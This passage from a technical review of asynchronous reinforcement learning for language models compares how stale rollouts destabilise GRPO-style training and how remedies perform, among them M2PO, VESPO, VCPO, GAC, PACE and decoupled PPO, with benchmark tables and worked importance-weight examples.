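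In the runs with $S = 32$, lowering the learning rate first postponed the collapse and then prevented it. Cutting the rate from $10^{-6}$ to $10^{-7}$ moved the collapse from update 32 to update 320. Cutting it by only another fifth, to $8 \times 10^{-8}$, brought $S\eta$ down to $2.56 \times 10^{-6}$, and the 3-billion-parameter model then trained for about 1,400 updates without collapsing. If the lower rate had only slowed the same process, the model would have collapsed at update 400.

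Song and colleagues also trained Qwen3-8B on a different set of problems with $S = 16$. At the three higher learning rates, it collapsed at updates 64, 128 and 320. The cumulative learning rate at collapse was again constant, at $6.4 \times 10^{-5}$, twice the value for Llama. At a learning rate of $10^{-7}$, the model was still stable after about 800 updates, although it had reached that cumulative learning rate at update 640. Because the experiment used only one synchronization interval, it doesn't test the effect of the lag.

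### How far these numbers carry

The agreement in the table is less exact than it looks. Song and colleagues record a collapse at the first set of transferred weights whose rollouts show the drop in reward, so the recorded time is always a multiple of $S$. With $S = 32$ and the highest learning rate, the collapse could have happened at any of the first 32 updates. Under the simplest version of the clock, the Llama results fit any cumulative learning rate between $2.88 \times 10^{-5}$ and $3.2 \times 10^{-5}$.

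Song and colleagues ran most settings only once, but for the 3-billion-parameter model at $S = 32$ they used three random seeds, which changed the order of the problems and the sampled answers. All three runs collapsed at the same recorded times at the four higher learning rates, and all three survived the full 500 updates at the four lower ones. The boundary at that interval is therefore unlikely to be due to chance.

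A bigger gap is that the grid contains no synchronous runs. At the two highest learning rates every run collapsed, and fresh data might not have saved them. The case against stale data rests on the two lower rates, where runs with short intervals survived and runs with long ones failed. Xu, Su and colleagues (2026), in *GAC*, supply the missing comparison for another small model, Qwen3-1.7B. With everything else equal, their synchronous run was stable, while runs with lags of 8, 16 and 32 updates collapsed at about steps 220, 150 and 130. (The two papers share an author, Haofeng Xu, so they are not entirely independent.)

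Those times are also a problem for the clock, because at a single learning rate all three runs should have failed together. The delay at lag 8 is consistent with the feedback model, since a run just above the boundary drifts slowly. But then Song and colleagues should have seen a similar delay. Their run with $S = 32$ and $\eta = 10^{-7}$ was at most a quarter above the boundary, and with the simple $\Phi$ above, it would have drifted at no more than 60 per cent of full speed. It should have needed more than 1.5 times the cumulative learning rate of the run with $S = 8$ and $\eta = 10^{-6}$ to fail, but the recorded times allow a difference of at most a third. A response that jumps almost to full speed at the boundary would fit better. Song and colleagues show that such a jump is possible, but their data cannot establish that it happens. They have not measured the drift itself either, but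 they propose comparing stale and fresh gradients at the same weights, which would show whether the bias reinforces earlier movement.

The numerical boundary does not hold for other recipes. The longest ScaleRL run allowed a lag of eight updates at a learning rate of $5 \times 10^{-7}$, a product of $4 \times 10^{-6}$, and was still stable after 7,400 updates. Its cumulative learning rate was by then more than 100 times the level at which the Llama models collapsed. Song and colleagues deliberately used plain GRPO with no further correction for stale data, whereas ScaleRL has a different objective, higher numerical precision and continuous generation.

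Li, Ling and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on the same problems as Song and colleagues, at a learning rate of $10^{-6}$ and with rollouts up to eight updates old. By the clock for that model, the run should have collapsed at update 64, but they report no collapse over 400 updates, only slower learning than in a synchronous run. Under the feedback model, the reason may be their smaller batches. They used 144 rollouts per batch instead of 2,048, which makes the gradient almost four times as noisy, and noise lowers the gain $\gamma$. That would move the boundary for Qwen3-8B to somewhere between $6 \times 10^{-6}$ and $1.2 \times 10^{-5}$, a range that includes this run's product of $8 \times 10^{-6}$. Developers can therefore expect a boundary, but they have to find where it lies for their own model and batch size.

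### Watching the direction of the gradient

If stale data causes a steady drift, successive gradients should point in similar directions. Xu and colleagues measured this with the cosine between each gradient and the one before it, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. The cosine stayed close to zero in synchronous training. At a lag of 8, its magnitude jumped at around step 180, about 40 steps before the reward fell. At a lag of 16, its magnitude began to rise at around step 80, 70 steps before the reward fell.

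Song and colleagues found the signal less dependable near the boundary. With $S = 32$ and $\eta = 10^{-7}$, the cosine settled at about 0.05 in all three seeds, much as in a stable run, and rose again only shortly before the collapse. Stable runs can also show a high cosine early on, while the reward is rising quickly.

AdamW may explain why the warning comes so late. The cosine uses the raw gradient, in which the weights with the noisiest gradients count most, but AdamW rescales each weight's gradient before taking a step. If a group of weights contributed a millionth of the total noise, and the steady part of their gradient were ten times as large as their own noise, they would move in one direction at almost full speed, yet the cosine would be only about 0.0001. Song and colleagues give this as a hypothetical example and have not observed such a group.

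Xu and colleagues use this signal in a remedy called gradient alignment control (GAC), which compares the absolute value of the cosine with two thresholds. Below the lower threshold, GAC leaves the update unchanged. Between the two, it shrinks the part of the gradient that lies along the previous gradient and leaves the rest unchanged. For example, with a lower threshold of 0.1 and a cosine of 0.4, it would shrink that part to a quarter of its size. Above the upper threshold, it skips the update.

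They tested GAC at a lag of 16 against plain GRPO and two methods that restrict the importance weights, M2PO and BAPO. The table gives average accuracy, in per cent, on seven mathematics benchmarks.

| Model | Synchronous GRPO | GRPO, lag 16 | Better of M2PO and BAPO, lag 16 | GAC, lag 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 24.9 | 21.4 | 22.8 | 24.9 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 38.9 | 32.9 | 34.1 | 38.4 |
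| Qwen3-4B | 54.4 | 47.0 | 49.7 | 54.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 53.8 | 48.0 | 49.8 | 53.7 |

GAC recovered nearly all the accuracy that plain GRPO lost to staleness. It doesn't change the rollouts or their importance weights, so its success is good evidence that repeated movement in one direction contributes to the damage. But GAC also shortens some updates and skips others, and the main comparison doesn't include a run with a lower learning rate, which was enough to prevent a collapse in Song and colleagues' experiments.

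### Capping the lag and moving the clipping range

Developers can also limit the lag directly. *AReaL* does this by refusing to start new rollouts when generation has run too far ahead of training. If $N$ is the number of rollouts so far, including the new one, $B$ the number per training step, $i$ the version of the current weights and $K$ the maximum lag, it allows a new rollout only if

$$\lfloor (N-1)/B \rfloor \le i + K,$$

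where the brackets mean rounding down. (The paper writes the maximum lag as $\eta$, which here stands for the learning rate.) With 512 rollouts per step, weights at version 10 and a maximum lag of 4, the system may generate up to 7,680 rollouts. That is enough for the ten steps already completed, the next one, and four more. Each AReaL step contains several updates, and the cap counts steps.

A strict cap brings back some of the waiting that asynchronous training was supposed to remove, so AReaL pairs a loose cap with a different objective, decoupled PPO. *A-3PO* (Li, Wu and Shen, 2026) explains the problem this objective solves. In ordinary PPO, the old policy is both the denominator of the importance weight and the centre of the clipping range. Suppose the probability of a token in a correct answer was 0.2 when the model generated the rollout and has since risen to 0.3. The token's importance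 weight is 1.5, above the usual limit of 1.2, so clipping already blocks any further increase when the new step begins.

Decoupled PPO keeps the old policy for the importance weight but centres the clipping range on a recent policy:

$$L_t = \frac{p}{\mu}\,\min\Big(\frac{\pi}{p}\hat{A}_t,\ \text{clip}\Big(\frac{\pi}{p},\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon\Big)\hat{A}_t\Big).$$

Here $p$ is the token's probability under the weights at the start of the current training step. In the example, $p$ is 0.3 and the ratio $\pi/p$ starts at 1, so the token's probability can rise to 0.36 before clipping stops it. The factor $p/\mu$ still gives the token its weight of 1.5.

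In its main test of the two measures, AReaL trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for 250 steps. Before training, the model scored 29.3 per cent on AIME24, the 2024 AIME competition. The averages below cover AIME24 and three other mathematics tests.

| Maximum lag (steps) | AIME24, ordinary PPO | AIME24, decoupled PPO | Average of four tests, ordinary PPO | Average of four tests, decoupled PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
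| 0 (synchronous) | 42.0 | – | 62.1 | – |
| 1 | 41.8 | 42.1 | 61.4 | 62.3 |
| 2 | 40.0 | 41.8 | 61.0 | 62.1 |
| 4 | 23.3 | 42.2 | 43.0 | 62.2 |
| 8 | 35.7 | 41.0 | 58.1 | 61.1 |
| 16 | 35.8 | 38.7 | 57.0 | 60.9 |
| No limit | 34.0 | 36.9 | 56.9 | 59.0 |

With ordinary PPO, accuracy fell as the maximum lag increased, except that the run with a maximum lag of 4 did far worse than those with 8 or 16. Its final accuracy on AIME24 was lower than the untrained model's. AReaL reports only one run per setting, all with the same random seed, so the lag-4 result may be bad luck, and any single result is weak evidence.

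With decoupled PPO, a maximum lag of up to 4 steps caused no measurable loss, and 8 steps lowered the score by about one point. Ordinary PPO was trained under the same lag limits, so much of the damage it suffered must have come from the position of the clipping range and not from the age of the data alone. Age still mattered, because without a lag limit even decoupled PPO gained only 7.6 points on AIME24, compared with 12.7 for synchronous training.

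Computing $p$ takes an extra pass through the model at every step, which lasted 4 to 8 seconds in the experiments of Li, Wu and Shen. Their method, A-3PO, estimates it from numbers the trainer already has:

$$\log p = \tfrac{1}{d}\log\mu + \big(1-\tfrac{1}{d}\big)\log\pi,$$

where $d$ is the lag in training steps. At a lag of 4, an importance weight of 1.5 gives a ratio $\pi/p$ of only $1.5^{1/4}$, or about 1.11, which is inside the clipping range. As data gets older, A-3PO therefore clips it less. With an 8-billion-parameter model, A-3PO reached a final test reward of 0.623, against 0.627 when the system computed $p$ exactly.

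The synchronous run in the same experiment reached only 0.443, although it had the freshest data. Staleness cannot explain why it did so much worse, and the choice of objective can matter more than the age of the data. In a second experiment, with a 1.5-billion-parameter model and easier problems, all three methods finished within 0.006 of each other.

### Tighter clipping for the most mismatched tokens

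Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Stale but Stable*, make clipping stricter for the tokens whose probabilities have changed most. They call the method a staleness-adaptive trust region (SAT), a trust region being a limit on how far training may move the policy away from a reference. For each token, SAT takes the size $u$ of the logarithm of the importance weight and finds the value $q$ that 90 per cent of the tokens in the batch do not exceed. Tokens above $q$ get a narrower clipping range, multiplied by

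$$\frac{1}{1+(u/q)^2}.$$

The factor is about one half just above $q$ and one fifth at twice $q$. If $q$ is 0.05 and a token in a correct answer has an importance weight of 1.105, then $u$ is about 0.1 and the upper limit drops from 1.2 to 1.04. Ordinary clipping would let the token's probability rise further, but SAT stops it. SAT tightens only the limit in the direction the token has already moved, so updates can still bring its probability back.

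Yang and colleagues trained Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base, a mixture-of-experts model, with the training program sending new weights to the generating program after either every update or every eight updates. With eight updates between sends, plain GRPO collapsed at around step 429 and plain GSPO at around step 424. GSPO's best AIME24 score at that setting was 31.5 per cent, or 32.7 with SAT added. With R3, which makes the training program use the same experts as the generating program, the scores were 33.1 and 34.8.

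These gains are small. Each score comes from eight attempts at each of 30 problems, so SAT's advantage amounts to three or four more correct answers out of 240. The absence of a late collapse is stronger evidence that SAT helps, but it does not show that old data is the cause. The importance weight also reflects numerical differences between the two programs, and SAT cannot separate their effect from that of old data. SAT tightens the limits for up to a tenth of the tokens even when all the data is fresh, because it recalculates $q$ for each batch.

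### Where the lag builds up

Some of the lag serves no purpose, because finished rollouts can sit in a queue while the trainer works through older ones. Dong, Goel and Yu (2026), in *Predicting and Controlling Staleness in Fully Asynchronous RL Training*, derive a formula for the total. When generation is slower than training, the average lag is approximately

$$\frac{C M}{B} + \rho,$$

where $C$ is the number of rollouts in progress at once, $B$ the number per update, $M$ the average length of the longest answer in a group divided by the average length of all answers, and $\rho$ the speed of generation relative to training. In one of their runs with Qwen3-8B, $C$ was 120, $B$ was 240, $M$ was 1.42 and $\rho$ was 0.63. The formula gives 0.71 updates of lag during generation and 0.63 in the queue, 1.34 in total, and the measured value was 1.26. The average length of the answers drops out,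 because longer answers delay the updates by the same proportion.

Doubling the batch size halves the lag that builds up during generation. But in the feedback model of Song and colleagues, this reduces the danger by only about 30 per cent, because a larger batch also has less noise to break up the drift. The benefit disappears if the developer also raises the learning rate in proportion to the square root of the batch size, as is common.

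When generation is faster than training, the queue fills up and the system has to discard some rollouts. Dong and colleagues found that discarding every rollout above a maximum lag favours short answers, because long ones are older when they finish. Dropping the oldest groups when the queue is full instead avoids most of this bias.

Li, Ling and colleagues offer a more selective method, PACE, based on their division of lag into a generation part and a waiting part. PACE sets a target for the number of finished rollouts in the queue and discards a share that depends on the excess. If the target is 150 and the queue holds 200, it aims to discard a quarter, though it averages this share over time to avoid sudden changes. To decide which rollouts to discard, it gives each one the score

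$$K_{\text{wait}} + F\,K_{\text{gen}},$$

where $K_{\text{wait}}$ and $K_{\text{gen}}$ are the two parts of the lag. The factor $F$ lies between 0 and 1 and depends on how much the new weights changed the probabilities of the text the model had already generated. A rollout with 2 updates of waiting lag and 1.5 of generation lag would score 2.15 if $F$ is 0.1 and 3.35 if $F$ is 0.9. Long answers can therefore stay in the training data if the policy still generates them with similar probabilities.

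Li, Ling and colleagues compared the methods at their best evaluation within 300 steps, using the average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks.

| Method | Qwen3-8B, answers in one turn | Qwen3-4B-Instruct, several turns with code execution |
|---|---|---|
| Synchronous | 41.1 | 45.1 |
| Asynchronous, no filtering | 36.3 | 29.2 |
| M2PO | 38.8 | 39.1 |
| PACE, ranking by generation lag only | 36.2 | 44.2 |
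| PACE, ranking by total lag | 39.2 | 45.8 |
| PACE, full score | 41.3 | 47.9 |

PACE took 28.2 seconds per step in the timing test, compared with 26.2 for unfiltered asynchronous training and 97.0 for synchronous training. It reduced the waiting lag of the rollouts that reached the trainer but not their generation lag. It still matched synchronous training on the one-turn problems, which suggests that waiting in the queue caused most of the harm there. Ranking rollouts by generation lag alone didn't help on those problems, but it recovered most of the lost performance on the tasks with code execution. All the PACE variants use the same rule to decide how much to discard, so on those tasks keeping the queue short may matter more than choosing which rollouts to drop.

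## The view that badly weighted data is the cause

A model can still learn a great deal from old rollouts. In *Prosperity Before Collapse*, Zheng, Zhao and Chen (2026) trained six models of 1.7 to 32 billion parameters on rollouts that were 256 to 259 updates old, compared with 0 to 3 in their runs on fresh data. They stored every new rollout for 256 updates, then trained on it once. The lag varied because each training step contained four updates.

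With ordinary clipping, models trained on stale rollouts were less accurate than those trained on fresh data. When Zheng and colleagues removed the clipping, the models learned much faster from the same stale rollouts, and sometimes matched the runs on fresh data, before they collapsed. This improvement shows that the stale rollouts contained useful information. Zheng and colleagues conclude that clipping had discarded too much of it, and that without clipping a few extreme importance weights destabilized the run.

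*Asynchronous LLM Post-Training* (He, Jin and colleagues, 2026) gives a theoretical reason for this view. In many other kinds of asynchronous training, a processor computes a gradient for old model weights and the optimizer applies it to new ones. In reinforcement learning, the trainer computes the gradient for the current model, and only the answers are old. If the trainer multiplies each answer's contribution by the exact importance weight, the average update is correct however old the answers are. But staleness makes the importance weights more unequal, which makes each update noisier. Developers then cap the importance weights or discard answers to reduce the noise, which biases the updates.

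Song and colleagues also trace part of the bias they describe to GRPO's approximate weights, so the two explanations overlap. If the age of the data is the problem, developers need fresher rollouts or smaller steps, whereas if the weighting is the problem, a better formula should let them use much older rollouts at full speed.

### Why exact weights explode

The exact weight of an answer is the product of the weights of its $T$ tokens,

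$$W = \prod_{t=1}^{T} w_t.$$

Lowering each of a thousand token weights from 1.01 to 1.001 reduces their product from about 21,000 to about 2.7. Real token weights lie on both sides of 1 and partly cancel, but the spread of their product still grows with the number of tokens. Suppose the logarithm of each token's weight varies independently with a standard deviation of 0.05, so that a typical token is about 5 per cent more or less likely than before. Over 1,000 tokens, the logarithm of $W$ then has a standard deviation of 1.6, so a change of one standard deviation multiplies or divides $W$ by about 5. Over 4,000 tokens, the factor is about 24.

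Li and Liu (2025) describe the choice between the two kinds of weight as a trade between bias and variance. Whole-answer weights have no bias, but their variance can grow like

$$(1+\chi^2_{\max})^T,$$

where $\chi^2$ is the average squared distance of a token's weight from 1, and $\chi^2_{\max}$ is its largest value anywhere in the answer. In the example above it is about 0.0025, which gives 12 for 1,000 tokens and about 22,000 for 4,000. No affordable batch could average out that much noise.

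Token-level weights avoid multiplying ratios across the whole answer, but they correct only part of the difference between the policies. Suppose the old policy began half its answers by defining a variable, and the current policy does so 90 per cent of the time. Token-level weights correct for the choice of opening, but not for how often the later text follows each opening. Tokens that follow a definition therefore get only five ninths of the influence they would have in fresh data, and tokens that follow any other opening get five times as much. A whole-answer weight corrects this by including a factor of 1.8 for answers that open with a definition and 0.2 for the others.

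According to Li and Liu, the bias of token-level weights can grow like $T^2\Delta_{\max}$, where $T$ is the length of the answer in tokens and $\Delta_{\max}$ is the largest gap between the two policies at any one token. Making answers four times as long therefore raises this limit sixteenfold. *Trust Region Masking for Long-Horizon LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) derives a related limit on the error in the predicted improvement. For an answer of 4,096 tokens and a very small gap of $10^{-4}$ per token, the classical formula allows an error of up to 1,677, although the reward can never exceed 1. The paper's new formulas reduce this to 8.2, which is still larger than the whole range of the reward. These limits describe the worst case, so real errors may be much smaller, but theory cannot guarantee an improvement.

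Li and Liu themselves consider the token-level bias tolerable when it comes only from updates to the model, because clipping can limit how far each update moves the policy. They expect trouble when the generating and training programs also compute different probabilities for the same tokens. *Sequence-level vs. Token-level Importance Sampling in RL for LLMs*, a blog post, goes further and favours token-level weights, though its author first preferred whole-answer weights. The theoretical case against token-level weights is therefore weakest when the data is old but the two programs' probabilities match.

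### How many answers really count

Effective sample size measures how unequal the weights have become. For $N$ answers with weights $W_1, \dots, W_N$, its share of the batch is

$$\rho = \frac{\left(\sum_i W_i\right)^2}{N\sum_i W_i^2}.$$

Equal weights give a ratio of 1. If seven of eight answers have a weight of 1 and the eighth has a weight of 20, the weights add up to 27 and their squares to 407. The ratio is $27^2/(8 \times 407)$, or about 0.22, so the batch is worth only 1.8 equally weighted answers. The eighth answer supplies 74 per cent of the total weight. If the weights are roughly unrelated to the gradients, the variance of the update is about 4.5 times what it would be with eight equally weighted answers.

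Huang and colleagues tracked this ratio in several runs that collapsed. In one, they trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics problems with a lag of 10 updates and whole-answer weights capped at 8. The ratio declined gradually and then plunged. The learner policy moved abruptly away from the behaviour policy, and training reward and test accuracy fell sharply. They saw the same pattern with a smaller model and on arithmetic puzzles.

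This sequence is consistent with noisy updates causing collapse, but does not prove that they do. The importance weights measure how far the policy has moved, so anything that makes the policy diverge will also lower the effective sample size. The ratio can also be low when the update is not noisy. *Intro: REINFORCE as Importance Sampling*, a blog post, points out that the ratio ignores rewards and gradients. If the answer with a weight of 20 has an advantage near zero, it hardly affects the update, but the ratio is still 0.22.

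### Why wrong answers are riskier

Stale data is more dangerous when the answer was wrong. Le Roux, Bellemare and colleagues (2025), in *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE*, explain this using REINFORCE, the basic method that multiplies each answer's reward by the gradient of the logarithm of its probability. If correct answers earn +1 and wrong ones −1, and the trainer uses neither importance weights nor clipping, training on answers $y$ from an old policy $\mu$ maximizes

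$$\sum_{\text{correct } y} \mu(y)\log\pi(y)\; - \sum_{\text{wrong } y} \mu(y)\log\pi(y).$$

The sum over correct answers has a maximum because no probability can exceed 1, but the sum over wrong answers has no maximum. Each tenfold cut in the probability of a wrong answer, such as from 0.1 to 0.01 or from 0.01 to 0.001, improves the objective by the same amount. The optimizer can therefore keep lowering the probability of an answer that the model has almost stopped giving, which eventually damages the rest of the model's output. Fresh data prevents this because answers the model no longer gives don't appear in it.

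Importance weights offer the same protection, since the weight of a wrong answer shrinks along with its probability. But they create a different danger when a wrong answer becomes more likely. GRPO's clipping sets no upper limit on the weights of tokens in such an answer, and He and colleagues note that this leaves the size of its updates almost unbounded. A strong push against a wrong answer makes sense when training has made the answer more likely, but Li, Liu and colleagues warn that a large weight may come from a numerical error instead. If the generating program gives a token a probability of 0.001 and the training program gives it 0.9, its weight is 900, and GRPO pushes the token down 900 times as hard as it should.

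Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE (TOPR), the method of Le Roux and colleagues, gives every correct answer a weight of 1, so the model learns to imitate a correct answer even if that answer has become unlikely. A wrong answer gets its whole-answer weight, capped at 1, so training pushes against it less as the model becomes less likely to give it. In a test with an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math word problems, plain REINFORCE lost much of its accuracy as the data became more off-policy, PPO stopped improving, and TOPR kept improving.

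Large developers also treat wrong answers more cautiously. According to Huang and colleagues, DeepSeek-V3.2's training discards an answer only if its advantage is negative and its average token weight is above a threshold.

### What each remedy keeps and discards

Most remedies replace the exact weight with a less extreme one. The table gives each formula and what it removes from the update. Here $c$ is a cap the developer chooses, and $\bar{W}$ is the average weight of the answers to one prompt. The last two methods come from *VESPO* (Shen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) and from He and colleagues.

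| Method | Weight in the update | What it discards |
|---|---|---|
| Truncated importance sampling (TIS) | $\min(W, c)$ | The part of an answer's weight above $c$ |
| Masked importance sampling (MIS) | $W$ if $W \le c$, otherwise 0 | Every answer with a weight above $c$ |
| CISPO | $\min(w_t, c)$ for each token | The part of a token's weight above $c$ |
| GSPO | $W^{1/T}$, clipped much as in GRPO | Whole answers that have already moved far enough in the desired direction |
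| M2PO | $w_t$ or 0 for each token | The most extreme tokens, until the average of $(\log w_t)^2$ is at most 0.04 |
| TOPR | 1 for correct answers, $\min(W, 1)$ for wrong ones | All weighting of correct answers, and any weight above 1 on wrong ones |
| VESPO | $W^{c_1}e^{c_2(1-W)}$ | Most of the influence of answers with extreme weights |
| GMC-GRPO | $W/\max\left(1, \bar{W}/(1+\varepsilon)\right)$ | Part of a whole group's weight, if its average is above $1+\varepsilon$ |

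In the batch of eight answers, TIS with a cap of 8 lowers the dominant answer's share of the weight from 74 to 53 per cent, while MIS removes that answer. Developers can also apply either rule to single tokens, or to the average token weight of an answer.

Li, Liu and colleagues propose a stricter form of masking, which discards an answer if the two policies differ too much at any token. They argue that a single such token makes the whole answer unreliable. But the rule is more likely to discard long answers. If one token in 10,000 exceeded the limit at random, the rule would discard about 10 per cent of answers with 1,000 tokens and 63 per cent of those with 10,000.

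GSPO takes the $T$-th root of the weight, which turns the product into an average. This keeps the weights close to 1 at any length, but it also removes real differences between short and long answers. If every token has become 0.1 per cent more likely, answers of 100 and 10,000 tokens both get a weight of 1.001, whereas their exact weights are about 1.1 and 22,000. When Shen and colleagues added the same averaging to VESPO, training collapsed at around step 350, while the original version remained stable. They attribute the collapse to long answers, which came to dominate the gradient and pushed the model towards even longer ones.

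#### M2PO

Zheng and colleagues designed M2PO (Second-Moment Trust Policy Optimization) to remove as few tokens as possible. It considers only the tokens that ordinary clipping could affect, which are those whose probability has already moved in the desired direction. It squares the logarithm of each token's weight, then removes tokens one at a time, largest value first, until the average of the rest is at most 0.04. At that average, a typical token is about 22 per cent more likely, or 18 per cent less likely, than under the old policy.

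Suppose 990 of 1,000 such tokens in correct answers have weights of about 1.1 and ten have weights of 10. Ordinary clipping with a limit of 1.2 would remove all ten. M2PO removes only five, because that brings the average below the threshold, and leaves the other five with their weights of 10. In training runs of Qwen2.5-32B with a lag of 256 updates, M2PO removed 0.06 per cent of tokens and GRPO removed 1.22 per cent.

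Such small percentages can matter because clipping tends to remove high-entropy tokens, which occur where the model's probability is spread over many possible next tokens. Zheng and colleagues examined 90 million tokens from a stale run and found that those with weights furthest from 1 also tended to have the highest entropy. The most frequently clipped tokens included "First", "Thus" and "verify", which often begin a new step of reasoning. The model probably learns the most from these tokens, but their probabilities also change the most between updates.

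The table shows average accuracy, in per cent, on eight mathematics benchmarks.

| Model | GRPO, fresh data | GRPO, lag 256 | M2PO, lag 256 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 25.2 | 22.5 | 25.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 49.3 | 45.7 | 48.8 |
| Qwen3-Base-1.7B | 33.0 | 30.4 | 36.6 |
| Qwen3-Base-4B | 50.7 | 40.1 | 51.3 |
| Qwen3-Base-8B | 53.6 | 46.7 | 55.1 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 51.6 | 47.0 | 52.6 |

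M2PO at a lag of 256 matched or beat GRPO on fresh data in five of the six models and came within half a point in the other. This is strong evidence that old rollouts still contain most of what a model could learn from new ones. The table has no results for M2PO on fresh data, which might have scored higher, so it does not show that stale data is better. Each score comes from the checkpoint that did best on the same eight benchmarks, so a late decline would not show up in the table.

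Even GRPO did not collapse with stale data here. Its run with Qwen2.5-32B lasted about 4,000 updates at a lag of 256. At any usual learning rate, that lag is far beyond the boundary that Song and colleagues measured.

#### VESPO

Shen and colleagues derive their formula instead of choosing a cap by hand. Any rule for changing the weights has the same effect as drawing the answers from some other distribution $Q$, so they look for the best $Q$. It should stay close to the old policy, which supplied the answers, but lean towards answers that the current policy favours, and it must keep the average weight below a fixed limit. The solution is

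$$Q \propto \mu\, W^{\alpha} e^{-\lambda W},$$

where $\alpha$ sets how far $Q$ leans towards the current policy and $\lambda$ enforces the limit. VESPO uses the same formula with $c_1 = \alpha$ and $c_2 = \lambda$, scaled so that an answer with a weight of 1 keeps that weight.

Shen and colleagues set $c_1$ to 2 and $c_2$ to 3 for correct answers, and swap the two values for wrong answers. The formula then gives the following weights.

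| Exact weight $W$ | Correct answer | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.15 | 0.006 |
| 0.5 | 1.12 | 0.34 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.20 | 1.08 |
| 20 | almost 0 | almost 0 |

An answer's weight never exceeds about 1.24, however stale the answer is. A wrong answer that has become half as likely gets a weight of only about a third, which limits the endless pushing down of wrong answers that Le Roux and colleagues describe. Training became unstable when Shen and colleagues used the settings for correct answers on wrong ones too, and it was slow when they used the settings for wrong answers on both.

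#### Group-mass capping

GMC-GRPO limits the average weight of each group of answers to $1+\varepsilon$. If a group's average exceeds that limit, the method scales down all the group's weights by the same factor until the average equals the limit. If the eight answers above belong to one group, their average weight is 3.375. With a limit of 1.2, the method multiplies every weight by about 0.36, which turns the 20 into 7.1 and each 1 into 0.36. The answer with the largest weight still has 74 per cent of the group's total, so GMC-GRPO limits how much a distorted group can affect the batch but doesn't change the imbalance within the group.

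He and colleagues chose this rule because it removes as little weight as possible for a given limit on the noise. The exact weights average 1 over many answers, so in a large group the average is usually close to 1 and the cap rarely applies. A cap on single answers, by contrast, still introduces bias in large groups. This advantage holds only while the old and new policies are fairly similar.

They also prove a limit on how much lag slows down learning. The relevant term is proportional to

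$$\frac{(1+\varepsilon)^3}{\log^2(1+2\varepsilon)}\,\eta^4\,\overline{\tau^4},$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\overline{\tau^4}$ is the average fourth power of the lag. Doubling the lag and halving the learning rate leaves this term unchanged, which agrees with the importance that Song and colleagues give to the product of the two. For TIC-GRPO, which simply discards every answer with a weight above $1+\varepsilon$, the corresponding term is about 460 times as large at $\varepsilon = 0.2$. The measured differences between the two methods are far smaller, so the formula is a poor guide to their size.

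### Smaller steps for unreliable batches

Huang and colleagues keep the noisy batches but reduce their effect. Their method, Variance Controlled Policy Optimization (VCPO), caps whole-answer weights at a fairly loose value, usually 8, and adjusts the learning rate $\eta$ for each batch:

$$\eta_{\text{eff}} = \eta\,\sqrt{\rho/\rho_{\text{on}}}.$$

Here $\rho$ is the effective sample size ratio of the batch, calculated from the uncapped weights, and $\rho_{\text{on}}$ is the ratio for fresh data, estimated from the first step or steps of an on-policy run. If $\rho_{\text{on}}$ is 1, the batch of eight answers with a ratio of 0.22 gets 47 per cent of the normal learning rate. The square root comes from the common rule for matching the learning rate to the batch size, with effective sample size in place of the number of answers.

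VCPO also changes the baseline, the reward that it subtracts from each answer's reward to get the advantage. Instead of the group's average, it uses the value that minimizes the variance of the update,

$$b^* = \frac{\sum_i W_i^2\,\lVert g_i\rVert^2 R_i}{\sum_i W_i^2\,\lVert g_i\rVert^2},$$

where $R_i$ is the reward of answer $i$ and $\lVert g_i\rVert$ is the length of its gradient. Suppose the cap has reduced the weight of 20 to 8, all eight gradients are equally long, and only the answer with the large weight is correct. The average reward is 0.125, so with an ordinary baseline this answer contributes $8 \times 0.875 = 7$ to the update. VCPO's baseline is 64/71, or about 0.90, and the contribution falls to 0.79. Each of the wrong answers contributes −0.90, so the heavy answer no longer dominates.

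Huang and colleagues compared VCPO with other methods at a lag of up to 12 updates, training Qwen2-1.5B on GSM8K for 400 updates. Runs with TIS, MIS, GSPO and M2PO all failed. One form of masking discarded every answer, so the model had nothing to learn from. Computing with FP16, a more precise number format than the usual one, only delayed the collapse. VCPO stayed stable and matched the synchronous run.

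Huang and colleagues chose A6000 GPUs for these runs as a stress test, because the generating and training programs' results can differ more than usual on them. Some of the failures may therefore be due to numerical error. However, the synchronous run trained smoothly, so the lag must have contributed. Runs with TIS also became unstable on newer GPUs, where VCPO again performed about as well as synchronous training.

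| Task (Qwen2.5-7B) | Maximum lag with VCPO | Accuracy before training | Synchronous | VCPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown (arithmetic puzzles) | 10 | 1.6 | 38.4 | 41.9 |
| MATH-500 | 10 | 40.2 | 72.0 | 71.6 |
| AIME 2025, with tool use | 2 | 5.3 | 26.7 | 27.8 |

On the tool-use task, TIS collapsed at a lag of two updates. In a separate stress test, VCPO stayed stable at lags of up to 128 updates and matched synchronous training.

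To check whether VCPO works simply because it takes smaller steps, Huang and colleagues ran TIS with a tenth of the learning rate. Training became more stable, but it was slower and reached a lower accuracy. The effective sample size stayed similar to VCPO's, as one would expect if small steps keep the old and new policies close together. A lower learning rate therefore also addresses the problem, but it slows down every update, whereas VCPO slows down only the unreliable ones. Adding either VCPO's baseline or its adjustable learning rate to TIS improved stability, and adding both worked best.

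### Results that conflict

He and colleagues tested the methods with much older data. They simulated an asynchronous system in which longer answers arrive later. The average lag was about 160 updates for the smallest model and 140 for the others. The table gives average accuracy, in per cent, on six mathematics benchmarks, with several answers sampled per problem.

| Method | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
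|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 21.6 | 28.0 | 36.1 |
| GAC | 21.5 | 28.8 | 35.6 |
| VCPO | 38.8 | 33.6 | 43.6 |
| TIC-GRPO | 37.8 | 51.8 | 58.0 |
| GMC-GRPO | 41.5 | 56.2 | 59.6 |

GAC, the method that weakens repeated movement in one direction, made almost no difference here, although it had recovered nearly all the lost accuracy at a lag of 16. The methods that reweight the data did much better, which suggests that weighting matters more as the data gets older. The table has no synchronous run, so it doesn't show how much accuracy the best methods still lost.

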